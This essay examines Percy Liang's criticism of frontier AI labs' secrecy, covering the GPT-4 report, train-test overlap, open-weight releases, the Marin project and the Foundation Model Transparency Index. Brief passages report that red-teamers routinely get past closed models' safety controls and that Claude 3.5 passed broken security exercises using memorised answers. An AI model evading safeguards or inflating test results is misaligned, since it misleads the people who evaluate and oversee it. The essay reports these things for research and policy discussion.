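# Percy Liang's criticism of secrecy at frontier AI labs

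## How AI labs stopped publishing, and Liang's first responses

Percy Liang is a computer scientist at Stanford University and a long-standing critic of how little frontier AI labs disclose about their models. These labs are the companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train the most capable general-purpose models. According to his profile at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Liang is an associate professor and directs the Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), which he and a group of colleagues started in 2021. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. Liang's group coined the term in 2021 because "language model" left out images, protein sequences and much else.

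Liang also has a commercial interest in the matter. He co-founded Together AI, which sells services for open models. On the podcast No Priors, in *What is the role of academia in modern AI research* (2023), he said part of the plan was for customers to use Together's platform to adapt open models developed by other people to their own uses. Together needs models it can download, so it has more to work with when developers release more of them. It would gain much less if OpenAI revealed what it paid the people who labelled its data. His commercial interest therefore bears on some of his arguments more than on others, though it doesn't rebut any of them.

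### Transparency, openness and the steps of release

Transparency means publicly disclosing information about a model's data, computing power, labour, evaluation and use. Openness means releasing the model's weights, code and training data for others to use and study. The weights are the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves.

A company could publish its data sources and electricity use while keeping the weights on its own servers. Meta did roughly the reverse with its Llama models. Liang pointed out in Stanford Engineering's *The future of AI Chat*, an interview from late 2023, that anyone can get the weights, but Meta keeps the data to itself. Such models are called open-weight models. Liang described openness as a spectrum. He put EleutherAI, a research group that publishes its weights, code and data, at one end, and companies that offer only API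 access at the other. API access lets customers send a model inputs and receive outputs through the company's servers without holding the weights.

In May 2022 Meta AI announced OPT-175B, a language model with as many parameters as OpenAI's GPT-3. Meta published the code and some smaller models, and let researchers apply for access to the largest one. Liang responded with a Twitter thread, and the language-industry news site Slator quoted its opening. He called the release "an exciting step towards opening new opportunities in research" and ranked releases by how much research they allow.

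*The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, a blog post of 17 May 2022, sets out what each level of access to a model allows. Liang wrote it with his frequent co-author Rishi Bommasani and the philosophers Kathleen Creel and Rob Reich. The post explains that a paper describes how a developer built a model, though seldom in enough detail for outsiders to rebuild it. A developer can also run tests on a researcher's behalf. That gives the developer tight oversight, but a person has to handle every request, and the researcher cannot immediately follow up a surprising answer. API access removes that bottleneck, and the developer can still watch for misuse and cut people off. With the weights, a researcher can also invent new methods of fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a purpose.

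These forms of access all concern a model that already exists. To find out why a model behaves as it does, a researcher may need to train another one differently, which the paper said requires code, training data (which developers rarely shared) and computing power. With these, outsiders can try new designs or remove part of the data and see what changes. This kind of access is also the most expensive to provide, but the paper called it, and especially the computing power, essential to fundamental improvements in the long run.

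### The 2022 call for shared norms

Liang and Bommasani had argued for public discussion of norms since CRFM's first months, and in *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021) they called it necessary for working out good practice. By the following spring, developers had taken different approaches to releasing their models. Liang and colleagues counted EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience, a project led by the company Hugging Face, among those that favoured broad release. OpenAI gave API access to the public, and Microsoft gave it to selected academics. Google and DeepMind had released only papers about their largest models.

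The post objects to each developer setting its policy alone, though it does not demand that everyone follow Meta. It gives two reasons: one developer that releases something unsafe can harm everybody, and developers who work separately keep rediscovering the same harms for themselves. The first reason is a worry about too much release, although Liang is now known for criticizing secrecy. The post adds that even if the public release of every current model were acceptable, it might not remain so, and that the pace of development called for caution.

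They proposed a review board to handle requests from researchers, one at a time:

1. A developer announces which models are available and what research it thinks most urgent.
2. A researcher sends in two or three pages setting out the aim, the kind of access needed and a plan for ethical and security risks.
3. At least three reviewers, one of them the developer, assess the proposal and may question the researcher.
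4. The board recommends approval, rejection or deferral.
5. The developer makes the final decision and, if it approves, hands over the agreed components.

Norms would then develop from decisions about particular cases, as case law does. Access would widen in stages, from colleagues the developer trusts to applicants it approves and finally to the public. Before each expansion, researchers should have had time to study the model, and it should have met a safety standard.

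The weak point is the fifth step, which let a developer overrule the board with no penalty except that other people would know. Liang and his co-authors hoped that discussion would change some minds, and that developers would welcome advice and the chance to share responsibility with the board.

Liang made the same case himself a month later, in a CS224U Podcast episode (2022) with his Stanford colleague Chris Potts. He said Google and DeepMind were "pretty tight-lipped", OpenAI was somewhere in the middle, and Meta had released its model "fully openly". That somewhat overstated Meta's openness, since researchers had to apply for the largest version. The individual choices troubled Liang less than the lack of legitimacy when each organisation decided for itself. He compared this to countries setting climate policy unilaterally in a world they share.

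Liang's criticism of the companies was also mild. OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs had just published joint guidelines for deploying language models, and he called them well-intentioned but short on detail. He wanted firm targets, such as a safety standard that models must meet before deployment. He said CRFM would handle any faults it found in models as security researchers do, by telling the company first and going public only if the company failed to act.

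In the interview, Liang also explained why he wanted companies to disclose more. CRFM had started after he half-seriously asked a colleague why they shouldn't train a GPT-3 at Stanford. (He returned to that ambition with Marin, his project to train a large model in public.) By 2022 he did not expect the center ever to compete with OpenAI or Google on scale. It aimed to evaluate and document what they built, so it depended on what they disclosed. He told Potts that companies knew far more than academics about the harm their models did in practice, while CRFM was working "under veil".

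### The GPT-4 report

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, amid what Guzman (2023), in *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4*, described as an increasingly heated race between technology companies. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) devotes a few lines to how the company built the model. GPT-4 is a transformer, the neural-network design common to nearly all such models. It learned to predict the next piece of text from public and licensed data, and OpenAI then refined it with human feedback. Critics seized on the next sentence, in which OpenAI cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models and wrote that "this report contains no further details about the architecture (including model size)". The sentence also excludes details of the hardware, the computing power used in training, the dataset construction and the training method, "or similar".

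Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI had also withheld the number of chips it needed for GPT-4 and the model's carbon footprint. OpenAI had described GPT-3 in a long research paper, and it was widely known that the model had 175 billion parameters. The company did not give a parameter count for GPT-4.

OpenAI left out details even in the parts of the report where it was forthcoming. Its engineers had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. This was a substantial scientific result, and OpenAI published the curve, but it scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's computing power equals 1. Readers can therefore see what fraction of GPT-4's computing power each smaller model used, but not the actual amount for any of them.

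OpenAI did promise to share further technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. But it would take this advice only after it had made its decision. This was the kind of unilateral choice that Liang and his co-authors had objected to ten months before.

OpenAI has not gone back to publishing the way it did with GPT-3. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a review of the company's models, found that the documentation for later models, including GPT-5, was scattered across launch posts, model pages and system cards (a developer's own accounts of a model's tests and risks).

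CRFM responded within days. Stanford HAI's *AI Spring* (2023), a round-up of the week's releases, carries no author's name and uses "we" for CRFM. Under the heading "Worsening Transparency", the center wrote that many leading organisations were disclosing less as AI became more useful, and that nothing typified this more than the GPT-4 report. It quoted OpenAI's sentence in full. (CRFM staff used the sentence again in 2024: in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), part of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, they cited it as the reason for giving GPT-4 a zero on the size of its training data.)

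The post also praised several developers for their openness, including Together, which had published the code, weights and training data for its chatbot OpenChatKit. The post does not mention that CRFM's director co-founded Together. The praise may well have been deserved, since few developers released that much, but an article about transparency should have disclosed the connection.

Statements by Liang from those days are hard to find. The sharpest criticism came from others, such as Prithviraj Ammanabrolu of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, whom Vice quoted: "It's a product. Not science." The nearest thing from Liang is *Ecosystem Graphs* (Bommasani, Soylu et al., 2023), a paper he co-wrote that catalogues datasets, models and applications and maps which depend on which others, including Bing's reliance on GPT-4. By 16 March, two days after GPT-4's release, the catalogue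 had 262 entries from 63 organisations. Its stated aim was "minimum transparency".

In June Liang was more pointed in a comment to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency. He wrote it with Bommasani, Daniel Zhang and the team behind the newsletter AI Snake Oil, which summarised it in *Three Ideas for Regulating Generative AI*. In the comment, which Stanford HAI (2023) published, they warned that without enough transparency, foundation models would repeat the avoidable errors of social media. They asked the government to pay for public evaluations and for monitoring of the supply chain behind AI products, and to encourage research on safeguards for open-source models.

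### "A retreat of that open culture"

The best source for what Liang thought that spring is the No Priors interview. It came out on 9 March 2023, five days before GPT-4, so it cannot be a reply to OpenAI's report. Liang mentioned GPT-4 only as a model that "might come out at some point".

Liang told the hosts, Sarah Guo and Elad Gil, that deep learning had benefited for a decade from a culture of openness. Researchers published their work and shared their tools and datasets, which helped startups and hobbyists as well as universities. He now saw "a retreat of that open culture", with models available only through APIs and outsiders not quite knowing what went into them.

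When Guo asked why, Liang called the change "very natural", according to the transcript from No Priors. He said that training these models takes a great deal of capital, that they create a great deal of value, and that a company that has one will want to protect its advantage. He also raised safety, saying that opening up the models of the day would "be maybe okay", but that future ones could be extremely good and people might have to think more carefully before releasing them. OpenAI gave the same two reasons, in the same order, in its report five days later.

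Liang made a modest request, that the public have at least some idea of what data goes into a model and what instructions its developers use to align it with human values. Companies said they had aligned their models, he observed, but outsiders could not tell whose values they had chosen or who had made the choice. He compared the disclosure he wanted to the nutrition label on food. He called transparency "necessary but not sufficient" and said that without some of it, people could not even begin to discuss policy.

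## Liang's case that secrecy harms science, accountability and safety

Besides his concerns about policy, Liang argued that researchers cannot interpret a model's test scores unless they know what its developer trained it on.

### Test scores and training data

AI companies advertise new models with their scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions in mathematics, coding, law and other subjects. A high score should mean that a model can solve a certain kind of problem, but it means much less if the model was trained on the same questions. Most benchmarks are public and developers train on text from all over the web, so test questions easily end up in the training data. Researchers call this train-test overlap, and outsiders cannot measure it directly without access to the training data.

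Liang called model evaluation "fundamentally broken" for this reason in an interview with Air Street Press in autumn 2024, a few weeks after California's governor signed a law on disclosing training data. His evidence was a paper he had just co-written, *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). For the flagship models of 30 developers, the team searched papers, technical reports and company websites for any account of overlap between training and test data. A model scored 1 if its developer had released the training data, or had published overlap figures for the tests it reported and clearly explained how it got them. Otherwise it scored 0, and the developer had a chance to object or to publish more.

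Nine of the 30 passed, including three whose developers supplied information only after the researchers contacted them. EleutherAI, the Allen Institute for AI, the BigCode project and Together, Liang's company, had released their data. OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, Apple and Writer had published an analysis or had filtered out test questions beforehand. Anthropic and xAI had published nothing on overlap for the models in question, and Google had given too little detail.

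In the interview, Liang gave the example of GPT-4's record on Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 solved every pre-2021 problem it was given and none of the newer ones. The evidence comes from a Twitter post, and the older set had only ten problems, which Liang did not mention. Still, ability alone seems unlikely to explain such a clean split by date.

But the example supports Liang's remedy less than he implied. GPT-4 is one of the nine models that passed, because OpenAI had published an overlap analysis. According to Zhang and colleagues, OpenAI had also said the Codeforces test was free of contamination. A developer can therefore publish an overlap statistic and still leave readers with the wrong impression.

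The paper's scores do not reflect how good each developer's method was, and the paper describes weaknesses in the usual one. Most developers look for runs of identical words in the test and the training data. This method misses translated or paraphrased questions and flags harmless stock phrases, such as the standard wording of a law school admission question. Developers also use different lengths and thresholds, so readers cannot compare companies' figures. If developers released the data itself, other people could apply better methods, but that would require far more of a company than publishing a percentage.

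Outsiders can also learn something without any disclosure. Somebody found the Codeforces discrepancy by trying newer problems. Zhang and colleagues regard new test sets and secret ones as useful checks, but a new test loses its value once developers train on later data, and the public has to trust whoever keeps a secret one.

The count of nine covers models with results from before September 2024, so it is weak evidence about current ones. Some developers now report scores on both an older and a newer exam. Microsoft AI (2026), for example, reported that its model MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 94.5% on the 2026 one. Memorised answers can't explain much of a result like that unless the newer exam also leaked into the training data.

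The same doubt has since come up over harder tasks. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues added an example from Anthropic, which had reported a "zero to one" moment in Capture the Flag exercises, where the solver must find a string hidden in a computer system. The research group Transluce found that Claude 3.5 had "solved" some broken exercises by producing answers it had memorised.

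### Whether disclosure makes companies accountable

Liang set out his argument about accountability in *Transparency for Foundation Models*, an essay for the newsletter The Batch at the end of 2023. He listed what the public did not know about GPT-4, Gemini and Claude: what data their developers had used, who had created it and under what working conditions, which values the models followed, and how people were using them. He expected assistants like ChatGPT to become the main way people find information and make decisions, in which case a model's biases would affect nearly everyone. "Without transparency, there is no accountability," he wrote, adding that people had already seen the result with social media. He gave no example, so the comparison adds little to his argument.

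The following spring, in Imbue's podcast interview *On the paradigm shift and societal effects of foundation models* (2024), Liang said that writers and photographers got neither credit nor payment when companies trained models on their work. He imagined a system that would trace a model's output to its sources and pay their creators, though he admitted he had no technical answer. He also objected to a few people "behind closed doors" deciding a model's values.

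Read literally, Liang's slogan means only that accountability requires disclosure. A company could publish what it pays its data labellers and keep paying them the same unless customers left or a court or regulator intervened. Liang seems to accept this. In the Batch essay, he compared AI to a speeding truck, with nobody sure where it is going. Transparency would turn on the headlights and evaluation would provide a map, but someone would still have to steer. For that, he wanted a democratic way to choose a model's values, though he was vague about how it would work.

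The companies' reluctance to disclose their training data is decent evidence that disclosure has consequences. Liang had described a competitive motive for secrecy in 2023. He told Air Street Press that companies also keep quiet about their data to avoid costly lawsuits, and he mentioned OpenAI and the New York Times. Copyright owners can sue a company over what they learn about its data, so disclosing it could lead fairly directly to accountability. People who dislike the values a company has trained into its chatbot have no such obvious remedy. Liang's explanation also qualifies the Batch essay's hopeful claim that many kinds of transparency suit companies' incentives, which may be true of good documentation but is much harder to believe of training data.

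### Which safety arguments need the weights

AI companies give safety as a reason for withholding information. Liang told Air Street Press that "openness is essential for safety" and that there was no trade-off between the two. He had made much the same case in a Twitter thread in November 2023. He mixed several arguments that support different measures.

A researcher who wants to trace how a model arrives at a false answer, or test whether a little extra training removes its safeguards, generally needs the model's weights. Liang credited Meta's Llama models with enabling safety work that might not otherwise have happened. Researchers at Stanford CRFM have likewise called weights essential for several kinds of security and safety research and for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and said that access to training data would help further.

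This is a good argument for giving researchers access, but that does not require every developer to publish its weights. A lab could let approved outsiders work with the weights under supervision. The review board Liang proposed in 2022 would have allowed something close to this.

Liang also argued that outsiders can audit open systems. Much of the internet runs on open-source software such as Linux and Apache, and he said openness made this software more secure and more trusted. The analogy works better for a fully open-source model than for Llama. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a programmer reads a line of Linux to see what it does. An auditor who wanted to explain a model's behaviour would also want the training data and code, which Meta withheld. Some other audits, such as checking whether a company trained on pirated books, require a record of the data but not the weights.

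Liang also argues that closed AI could concentrate power. Disclosure alone would not prevent this, because a company could publish everything about its data and its workers and still decide alone who may use its model, and at what price. If other people can download the weights, they can run the model themselves and adapt it. In *Are open foundation models actually more risky than closed ones?*, Liang, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues warned that closed AI could produce "a concentration of power never before seen in the history of capitalism". This argument suits Together's business better than any of Liang's others.

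Liang also said that testers who deliberately attacked closed models routinely got past their safety controls within hours. He said this suggested that keeping the weights secret did not guarantee protection against misuse and that developers understood their models poorly. He wanted people to study the weaknesses in public before anyone built critical infrastructure on such models. Releasing weights may also create dangers. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), a brief Liang co-wrote, uses the term "marginal risk" for the harm beyond what closed models and older technology already allow.

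### From open weights to open development

In March 2023 Liang asked for at least some idea of what went into a model, but by autumn 2024 he wanted much more. He told Air Street Press that Llama 3 and Mixtral, a model from the French company Mistral, were open-weight rather than open-source, because an open-source model comes with full information about its code and data. He said people had grown used to "a low standard of transparency" and were happy just to get the weights. Liang himself had been fairly happy when Meta released OPT in 2022. He also raised a practical problem, that people who fine-tune a model without its original data risk "catastrophic forgetting", in which the model loses old abilities as it learns new ones.

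Liang applied the same test in January 2025 to DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had just released R1, and said its models were open-weight but not open-source. Others now make the same distinction. Lambert (2026), in a Harvard lecture titled *Open Language Models*, defined open source as weights plus training data and code. James Landay, a Stanford colleague of Liang's who directs HAI, said in Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren’t Enough* (2026) that a model people can download but whose making they cannot examine is "not an open model" but "open distribution."

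Even a full open-source release usually comes after the developer has finished and tidied up the work, so outsiders don't see the failed experiments or learn why the developer chose one design over another. To address this, Liang and the engineer David Hall started Marin at Stanford in 2024 and announced it in May 2025. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford’s Marin foundation model*, described it as an "open lab" that shares the whole process as well as the model, an approach Liang calls open development.

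A Marin experiment starts as a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. According to the Chinese news report *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (Huxiu, 2026), the researcher first states the aim and hypothesis there, then submits the exact settings as code, which outsiders can help review. Once the run starts, anyone can watch its measurements online, and the record stays up whether or not the idea worked. In one experiment from Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports*, the team compared many passes over a small amount of high-quality text with fewer passes over poorer text, and concluded only that "There's no data like more data."

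The team first aimed to match Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, using only open materials. *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) reports that their model equalled or beat Llama on 16 of 19 tests. They then tried to train a model four times the size, which went less smoothly. One person kept the run going on most days, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

Partway through, the model's loss began to jump. Marin published the curves, and some people following the run said it was doomed. An outsider suggested skipping the training steps that looked abnormal, but that did not fix the problem. The team finally changed the model's design, using a technique that the Allen Institute, Google DeepMind and others had already reported as helpful. Published work from other labs, including one frontier lab, therefore helped rescue the run, which slightly supports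 Liang's view of science.

The team later found that they had trained the new model on test questions. The model did well on most benchmarks but scored about 22 points below the weakest comparable model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They traced the low score to a file of GSM8K test questions in a dataset they had downloaded. They had already changed their software to drop the file, but an old copy was still on their machines.

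Oddly, the leak had lowered the score, because the leaked copies lacked some tags that the standard test includes, and the model did worse when they appeared. The team went back to an earlier version of the model, replaced the data and repeated the rest of the training, and the GSM8K score rose from 54.7 to 69.1. A closed lab could have found the same mistake in its own data, but it would have had no obligation to tell anybody, and readers of its published score could not have checked.

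### The 535-billion-parameter run

By 2026 Liang was presenting Marin as a way to do advanced work. On 25 April 2026 he gave an invited talk at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, titled *Marin: Open Development of Frontier AI*. A month later he wrote about a run whose forecast the team had published before it began. The aim, Liang (2026) wrote in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run*, was to know that a model would be good "before we even start training". The team predicted a loss of 2.252, and Hall reports that the result was within 1% of that. OpenAI had published its prediction of GPT-4's loss only after the run, whereas Marin lets outsiders see the forecast beforehand and check it against the result.

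In August 2026 the team began its largest run, Marin 535B-A23B. The model has 535 billion parameters but uses only about 23 billion for each token, or fragment of text, because it sends the token to a few specialised parts of the network. The team planned to train it on 18 trillion tokens, including scientific texts and code. Huxiu puts the total computation at about 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That much computing costs far more than a university can normally pay. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the non-profit that now employs Marin's full-time engineers, credits a gift of computing power from the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife, Lori. Google donated the computing power for the earlier 8B and 32B models. Liang's open alternative has therefore depended on donations from a frontier lab and from the head of a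 company that sells chips to nearly all frontier labs. I would not call that independence from concentrated power, though neither donor controls how anyone uses the published results.

Before launch, the team trained a series of much smaller models and used them to predict how the large one would score on Paloma, a benchmark that measures how well a model predicts many kinds of text. The small runs also exposed a fault that could have wrecked the training, which the team fixed in advance. Open Athena called the published forecast a lower bound, since the engineers meant to keep improving the model as it trained. This makes the forecast a weaker test than it sounds, because a better score than predicted may reflect changes made during training and not the accuracy of the prediction.

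Hall wrote in early September that the run was going "almost boringly well" and matching its predictions. Pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, ended on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of schedule. Four days later, in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, Dial (2026) published the loss curve for all 18 trillion tokens and marked where the team had changed the data mix and lengthened the passages the model could read at once.

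BigScience trained a model in public before Marin did. Huxiu points out that it published its training logs while building the 176-billion-parameter model BLOOM in 2022. Open Athena says only that Marin's is the largest public training run.

Outsiders also cannot repeat Marin's work exactly, even if they have the chips. *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how the team assembled the data for its latest large run from 152 open datasets. The team lists them all and publishes its processing code but does not republish the data, so if a creator withdraws part of a dataset, later users of Marin's software will not get that part. Held accepts the loss because it leaves creators in control of their work. Here, Liang's call for science that others can reproduce conflicts with his call for fairer treatment of the people who make the data.

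Held's team also removes benchmark answers from the data by searching for exact 13-word matches. Zhang and colleagues had warned that this kind of search misses paraphrases. But the data's sources are listed, so anyone who doubts the result can try a better search on them.

The pretrained model still needs post-training, which turns a predictor of text into a useful assistant, and Marin has been further behind at this stage. In October 2026 the project released Snowball, a smaller model that had been through both stages. In *Post-Training in the Open*, Feuer (2026) put it nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. He wrote that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, had very little good public data and that the open software for it was immature. Other new labs get around these problems by buying private datasets and building their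 own tools, but Marin has chosen not to.

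## What the Transparency Index measured and found

CRFM first graded AI companies' disclosures against a draft of the EU AI Act. In June 2023 Liang, Bommasani and two colleagues took twelve requirements from the European Parliament's version and scored ten model providers from 0 to 4 on each. BigScience's BLOOM scored highest, with 36 out of 48 points. The grading could cover only what was in the draft, which legislators were still changing.

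That October the center published its own test, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their flagship models. A company earns one point for each yes-or-no indicator it meets. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) sets out 32 indicators on the resources that go into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 33 on the model itself, including its size, abilities and risks; and 35 on its release and use. Liang co-wrote the papers for all three editions with Bommasani, Kevin Klyman and others.

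### How a company earns a point

For the first edition, the team searched the web for public information about each model. Two researchers independently scored every indicator, then discussed the 15% of scores on which they disagreed. The ten companies had two weeks to object to their scores. All of them replied, and eight contested some scores.

In 2024 the team asked the companies to gather the evidence. According to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024), each company submitted a report on all 100 indicators and could include information it had never made public. Two researchers again scored the answers, then discussed them with the companies by email and video call. The published reports give a reason for each score.

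One indicator is whether the developer discloses the licence status of its training data. To earn the point, a company must break the data down in some meaningful way, even if incompletely, and link the licence status to those parts. For GPT-4, OpenAI's report mentioned licensed data, but not which data it had licensed, how much of it or from whom. Stanford CRFM noted "No decomposition of the data" and gave a 0. None of the ten companies had earned this point in 2023 either.

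Companies earn points for disclosing information, whatever that information shows. GPT-4 earned a point for labour protections because OpenAI had described some, such as compulsory breaks for people who label disturbing material. Under the published rules, OpenAI would have earned the same point by announcing that it did not protect these workers. GPT-4 scored 0 on wages because OpenAI had said that workers received a market wage but gave no figure.

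By 2025 companies were less willing to take part. CRFM contacted 23, and only seven agreed to write reports. The team wrote reports for six others, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek, with help from an AI agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the agent found extra information on about 13 indicators per company and missed information that people had found on about eight. It also returned material that only looked relevant, so researchers reviewed everything it found. All 13 companies could then respond to their scores, and their responses raised the average by nearly ten points.

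### The scores

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average of all companies | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest | Meta, 54 | BigCode/Hugging Face/ServiceNow, 85 | IBM, 95 |
| Lowest | Amazon, 12 | Adept, 33 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
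| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Average of these six | 36 | 54 | 43 |

The average score for 2025 is 40.69. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rounds this to 41, and other Stanford pages give it as 40. The 2025 edition assessed OpenAI's o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, so its scores do not describe the models of 2026. CRFM does not appear to have published a 2026 edition by early December.

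In every edition, companies have scored worst on disclosing the resources used to build their models. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each earned at most three of the 34 points available in this area. IBM earned all 34. It disclosed, for example, that its Granite 3 8B model had cost about $10 million, including $4 million for processing data and $2 million for the final pretraining run. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, was the only other company to give a total cost.

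No company earned the point for train-test overlap in the 2025 index, not even OpenAI, Meta or Alibaba, which had passed Zhang and colleagues' test with earlier models.

### Whether companies disclose less than before

When the first edition came out, Liang said of the previous three years that "transparency is on the decline while capability is going through the ..." (Tong, Reuters, *Stanford researchers issue AI transparency report, urge tech companies to reveal more*). The Index could not show a decline, because it had only one round of scores. Liang had other evidence of one, and the GPT-4 report was the clearest example.

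Seven months later the average had risen by 21 points. The Index itself caused much of the increase. A later version of the paper, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), estimates that information companies first published during the process added 14.2 points to the average.

In *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, published by Stanford HAI in December 2025, Liang and three co-authors reported that companies' scores had fallen. They mentioned that the criteria had changed, but not how much. According to Wan and colleagues, 55 of the 100 indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Some of the rest were harder to meet. A company could once earn a point for a vague description of what its model could do, such as "text generation", but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Its score could therefore fall even if it disclosed just as much.

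Most of the 17-point fall in the overall average between the 2024 and 2025 editions came from scoring different companies. The nine companies in both editions fell six points on average, from 55 to 49. The five that left had averaged 63 in 2024, and the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged about 22.

The six companies present in all three editions still scored higher on average in 2025 than in 2023, but Amazon and AI21 Labs, which started very low, account for all of that gain. The average for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38 in 2025. Anthropic rose by ten points, Google stayed almost level, OpenAI fell by 13 and Meta fell by 23. The harder indicators probably explain part of the two large falls. But both companies wrote their own reports in 2025, whereas in 2023 they got credit only for what the researchers could find, and that change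 should have helped them.

Better evidence comes from facts that companies once published and later withheld. OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as the provider of GPT-4's computing power but did not name one for o3. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta had reported using 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it published no technical report and gave only the type of chip and the total hours, not the number of chips. Mistral's score fell furthest, by 37 points, though its flagship had changed from a small open-weight model to a closed one.

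*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) avoids the problem of changing criteria by applying 24 of the 2025 indicators, all concerned with pretraining, to 41 models or groups of models. An AI model assigned the initial scores, and both authors checked every one. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next, the score fell 11 times, rose six times and stayed the same seven times. DeepSeek went from 6 points to 3 over several releases. Llama dropped from 10 to 6 and then recovered to 8. The study covers only models with downloadable weights, so it cannot show how transparency changed for OpenAI's or Anthropic's flagship models.

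There is good evidence that Meta and OpenAI disclosed less about their 2025 flagship models than about earlier ones. IBM and Writer disclosed more, and none of this evidence supports an industry-wide fall of close to 17 points.

### Open weights without much disclosure

DeepSeek scored 32 in 2025, Meta 31 and Alibaba 26, although anyone can download the weights of their models. Writer, which did not release its weights, scored 72. The five open-weight developers averaged more than the eight closed ones, 50 points to 35, but without IBM the open average drops to 39.

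DeepSeek's total is close to OpenAI's 35, but the two companies earned their points for disclosing different things. DeepSeek got 44% of the points for computing power, more than any company except IBM and Writer, because it disclosed details such as how long the final training run took and on what hardware. OpenAI got none of those points, but it got 60% of the points for risks and 71% for monitoring its model after release, compared with 20% and 0% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's disclosures would therefore be more useful to an engineer who wants to know how to build a model, and OpenAI's to a hospital worried about what might go wrong.

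Open-weight developers disclose especially little about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the information about training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Islam and Zaman gave open-weight models scores from 1 to 10 out of 24, and open-source models, which are released with code and data, scores from 14 to 18. Part of this gap comes from the scoring method, since access to code and data determined which group a model belonged to and also earned points. Even Marin, a project devoted to working in public, missed a third of the points, with each of its two models scoring 16. None of the 41 entries met the standard for reporting train-test overlap.

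### The argument over documentation

The most detailed criticism of the Index came from people who share Liang's dislike of secrecy. Lambert, Gyges and colleagues (2023), in *How the Foundation Model Transparency Index Distorts Transparency*, argued that the Index really measures how well a company documents a commercial product. EleutherAI published the critique eight days after the Index came out. The critics disclosed that they had worked on BLOOMZ, one of the models scored, or belonged to institutions that had.

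Critics of the Index calculated that releasing weights and training data earned only three points out of 100. A developer could put everything into such releases and still score as low as 30, while GPT-4 got 48. The critics also objected that many of the questions suit a paid service but make no sense for a research project. BigScience lost points for not saying how many people used BLOOMZ, but it had put the model online for anyone to download and could not know the number without monitoring users. The critics also found errors, such as the Index marking the owner of BLOOMZ's computing hardware as undisclosed when the BLOOMZ paper named it. Their corrected score for the model was 85, compared with 53 in the Index.

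The Index team replied that releasing weights does earn points, and listed six indicators. EleutherAI answered that GPT-4 had earned five of the six although OpenAI had not released its weights, which is a convincing rebuttal. The difference between openness and transparency is a better defence of the Index. Nobody can learn from a model's weights what its data workers earned or who uses it, so an index of public information has some reason to give few points for them. Nathan Lambert, the critique's lead author, defines transparency as "openness in good faith", so the two sides partly disagree about what the word means.

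The complaint about unsuitable questions is harder to dismiss. The 2025 edition avoids it by excluding academic and non-profit developers, on the ground that they work differently from companies. Lambert was an outside reviewer of that edition's 100 indicators, which cover whether developers share training code and enough detail to reproduce the data. But only about four of the indicators directly concern access to weights, code or data.

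The critics also predicted that companies would game the Index by hiring people to write documents. The 2025 results give this prediction some support. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the others averaged 25. IBM's answers closely followed the format of examples that the researchers had supplied. But IBM's disclosures were also substantive, giving outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data. Google, Meta and OpenAI all submitted reports and scored far below AI21 Labs and Writer, so the biggest companies did not get the advantage the critics had feared.

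Liang's commercial interest has little direct effect on the scores, since the Index has never assessed Together, and the 2025 paper discloses the connection.

### What the law now requires

The EU AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a summary of their training data. The requirement took effect in August 2025, and penalties for violating it took effect a year later. Wan and colleagues matched their indicators to the EU's template for the summary and expected scores on data to rise in the next edition. Nobody can yet check this using the Index's own indicators, because there is no 2026 edition.

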